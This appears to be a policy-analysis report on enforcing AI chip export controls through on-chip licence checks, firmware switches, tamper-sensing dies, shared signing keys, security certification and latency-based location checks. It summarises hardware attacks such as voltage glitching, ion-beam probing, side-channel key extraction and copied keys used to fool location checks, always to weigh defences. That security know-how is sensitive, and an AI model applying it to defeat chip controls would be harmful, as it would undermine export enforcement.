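Ansari's objection that 40,000 transistors leave too little room for defences against leakage and induced faults applies only partly to the main design. Constant-time calculations and random masking of the data prevent secrets from leaking, but a block that only checks signatures holds no secret. The objection is stronger for induced faults, because an attacker can make a check give the wrong answer without learning anything. To protect against them, a designer can add a detector for voltage disturbances, repeat the check or duplicate the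 circuit. In EE Times Asia's *Arms Race for FPGA Security Never Stops*, Jason Moore of AMD-Xilinx said the cost and complexity of this redundancy grow with the number of fault types it has to cover.

An H100 has room for larger blocks, however. If the added defences tripled each block to 120,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of the chip. Blocks ten times the original size would take up 5%, or 0.5% if the designer used only 1,000 of them. Ansari's objection therefore does not rule out the design, though a maker can fit fewer blocks on a chip if each one is well protected.

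A detector also has to react in time. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes how researchers lowered the supply voltage of an Artix-7 chip so quickly that its voltage monitor could not respond. The chip stopped working but kept the contents of its memory, so the attackers had unlimited time to read them. Attackers would learn nothing useful from reading a block without secrets, but a monitor that slow could still miss a brief disturbance during a licence check.

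### What thousands of blocks add

The design's main adversary is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to about $100,000 a chip, more than three times the $30,000 gain assumed in the earlier break-even examples. Such an attacker could afford slow work on each chip, so the design has to make that work unreliable as well as expensive.

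Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block without damage 99.9% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of bypassing all 10,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. To succeed on half the chips, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.993% per block. The most common ion-beam tools, which use gallium, are too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips, according to the paper, but a state laboratory may have finer ones.

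The attacker may not need every block, though. Chip makers routinely switch off faulty computing units and sell the rest of the chip, as Nvidia does with the A100. If each block controlled only the unit around it, an attacker could give up the units that stayed locked and use the others. It would be harder to work around locked blocks on routes that all the units share. The paper recommends checking the layout to confirm that every path for data or calculation passes through several blocks.

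A flaw common to all the blocks would also invalidate this calculation, so Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip. One kind replaces the random nonce with a counter that permanently changes one antifuse per licence, so daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. Another shares a secret key with the authoriser, in case quantum computers eventually break the public-key method. This kind would need the defences against leakage that Ansari describes.

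Another kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy, and the block requests 50 of them for each licence. After 100 licences, the buyer may have seen half the bits. The paper estimates that guessing the rest of an answer would then take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt a second. But a buyer who could request a new set of bits after each failure would need fewer attempts. With half the bits known and the rest guessed, each bit would have a 3/4 chance of being right, so each attempt would have a (3/4)⁵⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At two seconds an attempt, this would take about six weeks on average. Requesting more bits each time would restore the lost security.

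### A firmware switch on existing chips

A maker could provide a weaker switch much sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a version of offline licensing that chips could receive as a firmware update. Each licence permits a set number of clock cycles on one chip. In his example, 10¹⁵ cycles would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He estimated three months for a trial version, six for a more robust one, and a year to deployment. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the features this scheme needed, but didn't list the amount of free secure memory.

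One of those features is rollback protection. The chip permanently records the lowest firmware version it will accept, so the owner can't reinstall an older version that lacks the licence check. The chip must also record which licences it has used. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses for this, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. With 100 fuses and one licence per fuse, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Alternatively, the chip could request a new licence from the authoriser each time it starts, as the embedded blocks do.

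The firmware switch relies mainly on the start-up check for its defence. In the attack that Petrie and Aarne describe as the most common, someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the supply voltage at the moment the chip checks the signature. One success removes the whole licensing system, whereas the embedded design would still have thousands of other checks. The attacker might have to repeat the disturbance at each restart, but a small circuit left on the board could do that automatically, and the GA100 unlock showed that such equipment can be cheap.

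A mistake by the maker can be just as damaging. If the maker signs firmware with a flawed licence check, any chip that can still accept that firmware remains vulnerable. The authoriser can refuse new licences until the owner updates, but an owner who has bypassed the check no longer needs them.

Another difficulty is that owners of chips already sold have to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment when a company applies to buy more chips. Neither incentive would persuade someone using smuggled chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the suitably modest claim that firmware measures reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips but do not replace export controls.

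Hardware changes take much longer to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading designs would take one to four years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time older chips take to fall behind at the frontier. The firmware switch could cover part of this interval. Much of the authoriser's work, such as deciding which owners qualify, would stay the same when embedded blocks arrived.

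### A sensing die on the back of the chip

Neither switch stops an attacker from reaching the back of the silicon, where optical probing and laser faults are possible. In November 2026, AMD announced Versal TR, a family of chips that protect the back from within the package. They are variants of an existing line that combines processors with circuits the customer can reconfigure. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes how AMD bonds a second die to the back of the compute die, covering the whole surface. The second die contains an array of sensors for detecting physical attacks. If someone tampers with or removes the second die, the chip will not boot.

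AMD also advertises a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies but has not explained it. TechRadar infers that each sensing die works only with its own compute die, which would stop an attacker from fitting a substitute. The chips have an improved detector for voltage disturbances and a new one that catches disturbances on two supply lines at once.

AMD is offering three protected chips to buyers in defence, finance, networking and industry. Each has the same size and connections as an unprotected chip already on sale, so customers can develop a product with the unprotected chip and switch to the protected one later. If AI chips came in matching pairs like this, a maker could fit the shield only to exported chips and leave its domestic servers unchanged.

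The French research institute CEA-Leti presented a back-side shield in 2017, but cost has kept such designs specialised. Samples of Versal TR are due in the second half of 2027, so independent laboratories cannot test the chips before then. AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. TechRadar found that the product page did not link to the documents that list those methods. AMD has not changed its position on its server processors, and in September 2026 it declined to release mitigations for a physical fault attack on DDR5 servers.

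#### What a large AI chip would need

The back of the die is also where an AI chip's heat leaves. Suppose 1,200 watts flow evenly through 16 square centimetres of silicon. Silicon conducts heat well, at around 120 watts per metre per degree in a hot chip, so a sensing die 0.1 mm thick would raise the temperature by less than 1°C. The bond between the dies matters more. A layer of ordinary adhesive only 0.01 mm thick, conducting 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add nearly 38°C. A 0.002 mm layer of glass-like oxide would add about 1°C. A real chip has hot spots where the increase would be greater. The sensors would also have to tolerate rapid temperature changes without raising a false alarm.

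Bonding could also ruin some chips. If it spoiled 1% of finished chips worth $30,000 each, it would add about $300 to the cost of every good one. But technicians could replace a fan or cooler without disturbing the shield, which is not possible with an enclosure around the whole server.

Large AI chips often combine several dies in one package, and an attacker could target the connections between them. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* describes this problem in AMD chips built from several dies. The links between the dies were treated as internal and carried the configuration unencrypted, so someone who took the package apart could read it. An AI chip would need shields over every compute die, and encryption or further sensors to protect the links between the dies and to the memory stacks.

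### The danger of the signing key

If someone stole the authoriser's private key, which can unlock every chip, the damage would be hard to repair. In the embedded design, the matching public key is fixed in the silicon. In the firmware design, the maker could issue an update with a new public key, but a buyer who had the stolen key would refuse to install it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage. Each batch would then need at least one different mask, because the key is printed in the circuit.

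The firmware design has a second master key, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Someone who stole it, or an employee who misused it, could sign a version with no licence check.

If an accident or attack destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Backups in several places reduce this risk but give thieves more places to steal the key from. A network failure could stop the chips temporarily. Licences that last several days would give operators time to restore the connection or carry the messages on a storage device, but could also let a diverted chip run for longer.

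The cost of an outage depends on how many chips it affects. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, 10,000 idle chips lose about $205,000 in value a day, and a million chips lose about $20 million a day.

Buyers may worry more about deliberate shutdowns. Ansari argues that remote disablement gives whoever controls it geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets licences, partly because they might avoid refusing licences when that would bring bad publicity. A buyer might also suspect that the supposedly random nonces carry stolen data out of its data centre. The embedded design's estimate of about 10 kilobytes per request is closer to the output of 1,000 blocks than to that of 10,000, which would be 160 kilobytes per chip.

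#### Several signatories

Requiring several organisations to sign each licence reduces the risk of theft. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign, and Ansari reports a flexHEG proposal that would require signatures from all or most of a chosen group of governments. The blocks would not need to check every signature separately, because cryptographic methods let several parties jointly produce one ordinary signature.

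The number of signatures required also determines who can stop the chips. The table assumes that each of five signatories has a 2% chance of having its key stolen in any year and is unavailable 5% of the time, and that all these events are independent. These figures are illustrative.

| Signatures required | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance per year that thieves can forge licences | Share of time without new licences |
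|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 5 | 9.6% | Almost none |
| Three of five | 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| All five | 1 | About 1 in 300 million | 23% |

Ansari mentions proposals under which several jurisdictions would have to agree before anyone could disable the chips. If the chips need regular licences, requiring unanimous agreement to stop them means any one jurisdiction can keep them running, as in the first row. That protects the buyer best against a political shutdown but makes theft easiest. Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates forgery but lets any signatory stop the chips by refusing to sign.

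Three of five is the best compromise in this example, but real failures would not be independent. The signatories might use the same signing software, and allied governments might refuse together. For exports to China, a group of the United States and its allies would offer the buyer little reassurance. If Beijing and its partners held enough keys to issue licences themselves, the exporter could no longer stop the chips. Shared signing is therefore more useful against thieves and outages than in a dispute between the exporter's government and the buyer's.

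Ansari rates shared control of this kind as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one did not respond. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an approved update to the separate processor could change the rules for approving later updates, which could help when governments or alliances change. An update cannot change a public key printed in the silicon, although the holders of the matching private key could divide it differently.

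The volume of licences is another problem. If each block needed two licences a day, 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. If a power cut reset 10,000 of those chips, a system that could sign only 23,000 licences a second would take more than an hour to relicense them, even if it did nothing else. Computers would have to sign licences automatically for chips on an approved list. Officials could review the list but could not check each licence. If every signatory used a list compiled by one agency, that agency would in practice decide which chips could run.

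## What existing security certifications test

Designers did most of the testing of the enclosures and shields described so far, so an exporter would want an independent check. Other products get one through security certification, in which the maker pays an accredited laboratory to examine a device against a published standard, and a government body or industry council reviews the report before issuing a certificate. The schemes closest to what an exported AI chip would need are FIPS 140-3 (for devices that hold cryptographic keys), Common Criteria (for security products in general), and the payment industry's rules for card terminals and the modules that process PINs.

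### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices, chips or programs that store and use secret keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Its technical content comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the programme that validates modules against FIPS 140-3, and US agencies must use validated modules when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information.

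The standard has four levels. This table lists their requirements for physical security and for operators, based partly on a summary by the test laboratory atsec (2019).

| Level | Physical security | How operators identify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | No log-in required |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | By role or as individuals |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with sensors on covers and doors | As individuals |
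| 4 | A sensing envelope around the whole module, and active protection against abnormal temperature, abnormal voltage and induced faults | With more than one kind of proof |

A level 3 device may sense tampering only when someone opens a cover or door, so an attacker who drills through a side wall could avoid the sensors. The level 4 envelope, usually a conductive mesh, has to detect an intrusion from any direction and make the module erase its keys.

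A module receives a rating in each of 11 areas, and the lowest rating sets its overall level. In a November 2000 record that Cryptsoft reproduces, an IBM 4758 coprocessor with its operating system has level 3 overall but level 4 for physical security. An exporter concerned mainly with physical attacks would need to look at the separate ratings.

The maker also chooses where the module's boundary lies. Apple has submitted the key store inside its processors as a separate module, labelled level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. A GPU maker could certify only the small processor that signs reports. The counters that supply the numbers in those reports would then lie outside the certificate, and a buyer might falsify the numbers without touching anything the laboratory had tested.

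### How a laboratory tests level 4

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, lists the evidence the maker must supply for each requirement and the checks the laboratory must run. NIST modifies both standards for its own programme. For the level 4 envelope, the maker supplies drawings and an explanation of how the sensors work. The tester then attacks sample units, for example by cutting, drilling, grinding or dissolving the cover, and checks that the module erases its keys before anyone could reach them. The tester also pushes the temperature and supply voltage outside their normal range, and the module must respond by shutting down or erasing its keys.

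The result is a pass or a fail. NIST says the main goal of a security system is to make any attack cost more than its possible payoff, which is the idea behind the break-even inequality. But the levels do not correspond to sums of money or hours of work, so a level 4 certificate does not give an exporter a figure for either the development cost, F, or the cost per chip, m.

Certification tests can also omit several kinds of attack. Under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, a laboratory tested defences against power measurement only if the maker claimed to have them. *FIPS 140*, an overview archived in 2009, reports the criticism that this gave a false sense of security, because a certified module could still leak its keys through side channels. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for a current IBM card, lists an overall level of 4 but "N/A" for "Mitigation of Other Attacks", the category that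 includes power measurement. IBM may well have built in such defences, but the certificate does not show that it did.

NIST described requirements for these non-invasive attacks as the main change in FIPS 140-3, but it left the test criteria to a supplementary document. The first version of that document, in 2020, set no criteria.

The programme does not assess a module's supply chain either, so a backdoor planted at the foundry could go undetected during validation. NIST's *Validated Modules* leaves it to the purchaser to consider a supplier's ownership and reputation. NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the adversaries it had in mind, whereas O'Gara and colleagues want governance features to withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

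### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is an international scheme in which the maker sets out what its product protects and under what conditions, and a laboratory looks for ways to defeat that protection. Makers usually advertise an evaluation assurance level such as EAL5, which mainly describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Resistance to attack is rated on a separate five-level scale, based on a points score for each attack the laboratory finds.

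The official tables give points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, and the inside knowledge, access and equipment needed. Suppose an expert using only public information needs two months and some specialised equipment to defeat a server's protection, and must have the server for most of that time. The table shows this attack's score for an outsider and for the server's owner.

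| Factor | Range of points | Outsider | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) to 19 (over six months) | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **17** |

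To reach the highest level of resistance, a product must have no known attack that scores below 25. The server passes if the attacker is an outsider, who would struggle to spend a month or more with someone else's machine unnoticed. If the attacker is the owner, the same server can reach only the third-highest level. An exporter would therefore need to read the assumptions behind a certificate as carefully as the rating, because a maker that assumes a guarded data centre raises the score by counting access as difficult.

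The scale also stops at a level of effort that a state would consider small. An attack scores 17 points for taking up to six months and 8 for needing a team with several kinds of expertise, which makes 25 even with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. A product could therefore hold the highest rating even if the laboratory knew of an attack that such a team could complete in half a year.

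For smartcards, laboratories use a different table that scores an attack in two stages. "Identification" is the effort of developing the attack and carrying it out for the first time, and "exploitation" is the effort of repeating it on another card. These correspond roughly to F and m. The laboratory adds the two scores, so a very difficult development stage can partly make up for easy repetition, and an exporter worried about class breaks would need to see the two scores separately.

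### Payment terminals and modules

PCI, the payment industry's council, has separate rules for shop terminals and for the hardware security modules (HSMs) that process PINs in data centres. IBM (2023) says that PCI's PIN rules require HSMs for most uses in payment networks, and that its own 4770 card, which holds a FIPS certificate, also went through PCI's process.

PCI's terminal rules adapt the two-stage scoring. In recent versions, an attack that defeats the tamper response to plant a PIN-recording bug must score at least 26 in total, including at least 13 for exploitation, so a terminal can't pass merely because the attack took a long time to invent. These rules are closer to what an exporter needs than a FIPS level is, but the points have no fixed value in dollars. A criminal who steals PINs from one shop also gains far less than a state that unlocks 10,000 AI chips.

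PCI can approve an HSM for use at any site or only in controlled environments, where the operator is responsible for guarding the room. A restricted approval would be of little use to an exporter worried that the operator might tamper with the chip.

### The few devices at level 4

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with an overall FIPS rating of level 4, all from IBM or Private Machines. For comparison, a year later NIST's database contained 1,084 active modules of every kind, including software, according to hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, an unofficial mirror.

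Probably none of the four certificates is still active, because the ratings were given under FIPS 140-2. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules certified under that version in new systems, after which the certificates would move to a historical list.

| Device | Certificate under FIPS 140-2 | Under FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | Level 4, already historical before the deadline | — |
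| IBM 4769 | Level 4, expired 21 September 2026 | — |
| IBM 4770 | Level 4, issued August 2023, expired 21 September 2026 | Two versions in review on 30 November 2026 |
| Private Machines ENFORCER R1 | "Level 4 enclosure", issued May 2021 | Successor, the R2, awaiting review in September 2025 |
| Utimaco u.trust Anchor CSe | — | In process on 30 November 2026 |

The dates for the older IBM cards come from NIST's *Certificate #3164* and from *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* in the sec-certs certificate database. A dash means these records contain no entry, though one may exist elsewhere. The German manufacturer Utimaco designed the CSe for level 4 physical protection, according to its *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, but NIST's list does not give the level each applicant seeks.

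The R2's status is less clear. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* listed it in the queue, but it is not among the 172 modules NIST displayed on 30 November. NIST may have validated it since, Private Machines may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of nine modules NIST kept off the public list.

NIST explains that modules move to the historical list when their certificates are more than five years old or when the programme changes, so a historical certificate does not mean that anyone has broken the device. Agencies may still buy these modules for existing systems. But an export licence condition requiring an active level 4 certificate might exclude every device Petrie and Aarne counted.

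The delay would be more serious for an AI chip. The IBM 4770 went on sale with the z16 mainframe in May 2022 and received the certificate above about 15 months later. A generation of AI chips remains useful at the frontier for roughly three to four years, so a similar delay would take up a large part of that time. The certificate covers only ten listed part numbers and two firmware releases. When the maker fixes a security flaw, the certificate does not cover the new firmware until the programme approves an update, so an exporter could have to choose between certified firmware and repaired firmware.

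Private Machines' device is the closest to a server. The model names in NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) match those of compact Supermicro server boards, whose processors typically draw about 100 watts or less. The certificate is some evidence that a sensing enclosure can surround an ordinary computer. But one Nvidia B200 gives off about 12 times as much heat as a 100-watt processor, and a common AI server contains eight B200s.

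### How certified devices have failed

In the best-known break of an IBM coprocessor, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from an IBM 4758 in 2001 through its banking software, without tampering with its enclosure. The hardware had a level 4 rating, but the validation did not cover that software. The software let someone with the right permission create thousands of weak test keys and encrypt the same known value with each. Bond and Clayton could then search for all the keys at once, which made finding one thousands of times faster, and they used that key to export stronger ones. They needed about 20 minutes with the card, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. IBM changed the software.

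Certified smartcard chips have failed both physically and through their software. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former pay-television security engineer, described how he had opened an Infineon security chip, got past its protective mesh with a focused ion beam and read its data with tiny needles. The chip came from a family with Common Criteria certification. The attack took him months to develop, and he would have had to repeat the delicate laboratory work on each chip.

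In 2017, a team led by Masaryk University disclosed ROCA, a flaw that attackers could exploit without physical access to the device. Infineon's certified software generated keys with a hidden pattern, so an attacker could calculate some private keys from their matching public keys. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab published another Infineon flaw, called EUCLEAK. He recovered a signing key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts, by opening it and recording its electromagnetic emissions with about €10,000 of equipment. Roche estimated that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of resistance. Even good laboratories can evidently miss the same mistake many times, especially when successive products reuse code.

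Simpler attacks have defeated payment terminals. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), by Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, describes attacks on two Visa-approved models widely used in British shops. Sensors protected the processor and its keys, but the terminals exchanged card details and PINs with some cards over an unencrypted line. The researchers reached that line with a bent paperclip in one model and a needle through a small drilled hole in the other, without setting off the alarm.

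| Device | Route of the attack | What a repeat attack needs |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 | Software interface | Access to the card and one user's permission |
| Infineon chip (Tarnovsky) | Physical, probing the circuit | Ion-beam work on each chip |
| Infineon chips (ROCA) | Software flaw, no access to the chip | The public key and computing time for each key |
| YubiKey (EUCLEAK) | Physical, electromagnetic leakage | Opening and measuring each device |
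| Payment terminals | Physical, tapping an unprotected line | A few minutes and simple tools |

These cases were chosen because they are well known, so they are a poor guide to how often certified devices fail. None involved getting through a level 4 envelope, which is some evidence that the envelopes work, but most researchers would attack the software first because it is cheaper.

### When the owner is the attacker

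The owner of a certified device usually wants it to be secure. A bank buys a hardware security module to protect its own customers' PINs, keeps it in a locked room and installs updates. NIST relies on this cooperation. It warns that conforming to its standard is not enough to make a module secure, and holds the operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is adequate. An exporter of AI chips cannot rely on the operator in this way, because the operator is the party it distrusts.

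Some requirements would help a dishonest owner. IBM's level 4 certificate applies only "when operated in FIPS mode", and the operator sets the mode. FIPS 140-3 also requires a way to erase the module's keys on command, so that an owner can safely dispose of the device. A buyer could use this command to stop an AI chip from reporting, then claim that an accident was the cause.

In exceptional cases, certification can cover a device whose owner has a reason to cheat. NIST's list of modules in process includes devices from Pitney Bowes and Quadient for postage meters, which print proof of payment on envelopes. A meter's user could profit by making it print postage without recording the charge, much as a chip's buyer could profit by making a usage meter undercount. Many holders of pay-television cards similarly wanted free channels. But the owner of a postage meter has much less to gain than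 the buyer of 10,000 AI chips.

The buyer can also practise far more than a laboratory can. Suppose an attack succeeds on one chip in 20 and ruins the others. A laboratory that tried it on ten chips would have a 60% chance of seeing no success. A buyer who wanted to unlock a whole fleet of $30,000 chips would lose money, since each success would ruin 19 chips on average. But a buyer who needed only one shared secret could afford the losses. A buyer who kept practising might also improve the success rate.

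A certificate also reflects the attack methods available when the laboratory ran its tests. For example, the TEE.fail attack on server memory appeared after makers had sold the processors it defeated. A buyer keeps an AI chip for years and can wait for an attack that did not exist when the exporter approved the sale.

### Secrecy of design

Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper defences of the IBM and Private Machines devices. They attribute this to a common practice of keeping hardware designs secret, because attackers have a greater advantage against hardware than against well-designed cryptography. IBM does publish a 54-page security policy for the 4770 that describes the card's functions and rules of operation (IBM, 2023), but an attacker would learn more from the mesh layout and the sensors' thresholds.

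Secrecy forces the attacker to discover such details by taking devices apart, and Common Criteria gives an attack a higher score if it requires secret information. If the owner's attack in the earlier example required critical design secrets, its score would rise by 11 points, from 17 to 28, and the product would go from failing the top two levels to passing the highest one. If an employee then leaked the documents, the score would fall back to 17, again with no change to the hardware. In the break-even inequality, secrecy raises F but has little effect on m, so one leak can eliminate the value of secrecy for every chip of that design.

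The testing laboratory sees confidential documents under an agreement with the maker, but outside researchers do not, so their failure to report flaws is weaker evidence. The buyer can't check the device either. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. A sealed enclosure of secret design, certified by an American laboratory under an American programme, would do little to settle such a dispute.

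Publishing an enclosure's design does not necessarily make it easy to defeat. IBM's engineers published a detailed account of the 4758's architecture in 1999, and no one has publicly reported breaking its physical protection since. The strongest designs may still be secret. NIST's standard does not cover equipment for classified information, which the US government approves separately, and Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of government projects with more advanced defences.

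Some protection can also depend on secrets that differ between devices, such as the varying mesh layout of IBM's 4765. A maker could publish how such a mesh works and let the buyer's experts examine sample units without revealing the layout of any card it sells. The experts would still have to check that the delivered devices matched the samples.

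## Location checks, regular reports and what silence means

A certificate covers sample devices that a laboratory examined before the sale. Once a chip is running in the buyer's data centre, its signals are the cheapest evidence about it. The time a signed reply takes to arrive can be used to calculate the chip's maximum distance, and a regular report shows that the chip is still in contact. The buyer can stop both the replies and the reports by disconnecting the chip, so an exporter also has to decide what to conclude when the signals stop.

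CSET's researchers compared five ways of locating an exported chip: visits by inspectors, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and electronic geolocation using timed replies met all four conditions, and that the other methods were not secure enough.

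Timed replies are secure but imprecise. GPS can place a device within 3 to 100 metres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. But an attacker can fake GPS signals for about $200, and real signals may not reach inside a data centre. Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers can place a device within 50 to 500 metres, but an attacker can manipulate those too. A timed reply can place it only within 10 to 1,000 kilometres.

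### How a timed reply limits distance

A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The signal had to travel out and back, so:

distance ≤ v × t ÷ 2

where v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled and t is the round-trip time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows for at most 100 km of distance.

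Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and a landmark across the strait in Singapore receives its reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so whatever signed the reply is not in China. The signer may be only 30 km away, with routers and the signing circuit causing most of the delay. The reply doesn't prove that the chip is in the declared building, or even in Malaysia, because the 1,000 km circle also includes Singapore and much of Sumatra.

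A buyer can delay a reply but can't send it early, because the chip can't sign the random number until it receives it. Extra delay increases t and widens the circle, so it can only make a chip look farther away. A smuggler with a chip in Shanghai could not get a reply to Singapore in 10 milliseconds. A slow reply proves very little, since a congested network would also delay the reply from a chip that is where it should be.

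This suits a rule that only requires owners to show that their chips are outside China. IAPS recommends adding timed replies to chips for that purpose as soon as possible, and treats finding a chip anywhere in the world as a separate problem with several unsolved parts. One difficulty is that many geolocation programs estimate distance from delay, so an owner could shift the estimated position by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. If the exporter instead uses each reply only as an upper limit on the chip's distance from a landmark, the chip must lie where the circles around all the landmarks overlap, and added delay can only enlarge that area.

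The exporter also has to choose v carefully. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so the exporter might set v at 100,000 km a second, based on past measurements. IAPS warns that an adversary could send signals faster over dark fibre, an unused cable rented for private traffic. At the assumed speed, a 20-millisecond reply would put the chip within 1,000 km, but over a direct private line it could come from 2,000 km away, far enough to reach Hainan. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the full speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. Using that speed for v is safest, and the resulting limit of 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply would still rule out China.

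Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so even with a landmark in the city, a chip's reply would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. An exporter might have to rely on visits there.

A chip can also do the timing itself by contacting several servers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security circuits, warned that a private data centre could impersonate those servers and answer from close by. The chip would have to authenticate the servers before using the times.

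### Signing time and copied keys

The round trip includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 50 milliseconds, it adds 5,000 km to the limit, which makes the check nearly useless. The landmark could subtract 50 milliseconds from every reply, but if the owner found a way to sign in 30, the chip would seem 2,000 km nearer than it was. As with the private line, the chip looks closer only because the landmark has allowed for a delay that didn't happen. The signing circuit therefore has to be fast, or the exporter has to time a simpler exchange that the chip signs afterwards.

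A copied key defeats the check completely, because the response time shows only the maximum distance to whatever device holds the key. If a smuggler put the key in a cheap computer in Johor and ran the chip in Shanghai, adding landmarks would not help, because they would all measure the distance to the computer. Similarly, Maarten Bron of Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the identifiers from a decommissioned chip could in theory make one GPU pass for another.

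Without a copied key, the smuggler could only forward each random number from Johor to the real chip in Shanghai and wait for the response. If Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, forwarding adds at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so the chip would fail the check. A location check therefore works well against someone who can move chips but can't open them, but against a laboratory it is only as secure as the protection around the key.

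Chips could also check on each other. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described a system in which neighbouring machines regularly exchange messages to detect when one leaves. To avoid detection, a thief would have to move the whole group together. Combining this system with a landmark could make the location check more precise. If one chip is shown to be near Singapore and the others answer it within a few millionths of a second, they must be within a few hundred metres of it. One cheap computer holding copies of the chips' keys would also pass this test.

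### What a landmark network would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The two estimates can't describe the same network, since $1 million would pay for only about 13 such servers over three years. Using existing cloud servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 did with Google's, could account for some of the difference.

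Even the highest figure equals the price of only about 420 chips at $30,000 each, so cost is a weak objection. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. They warned that the tracking rules could cost too much and still fail. The risk of failure deserves more attention, because a copied key would easily defeat the check. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that timed replies have serious limitations and recommended visits as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

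### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects some of these signals. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with its servers. An official described the accuracy as comparable to other internet-based services, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. That suggests the software gives an ordinary estimate of location, which an owner can shift to some extent, rather than a strict limit on how far away the chip could be.

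Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is mainly a tool for running a data centre. The customer installs a small program on each server that collects temperatures, power use and errors and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Once a day, or on request, each GPU also signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. This signed check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H200s that the US government licensed for China. Fleet Intelligence could therefore monitor those H200s but not confirm their identity this way.

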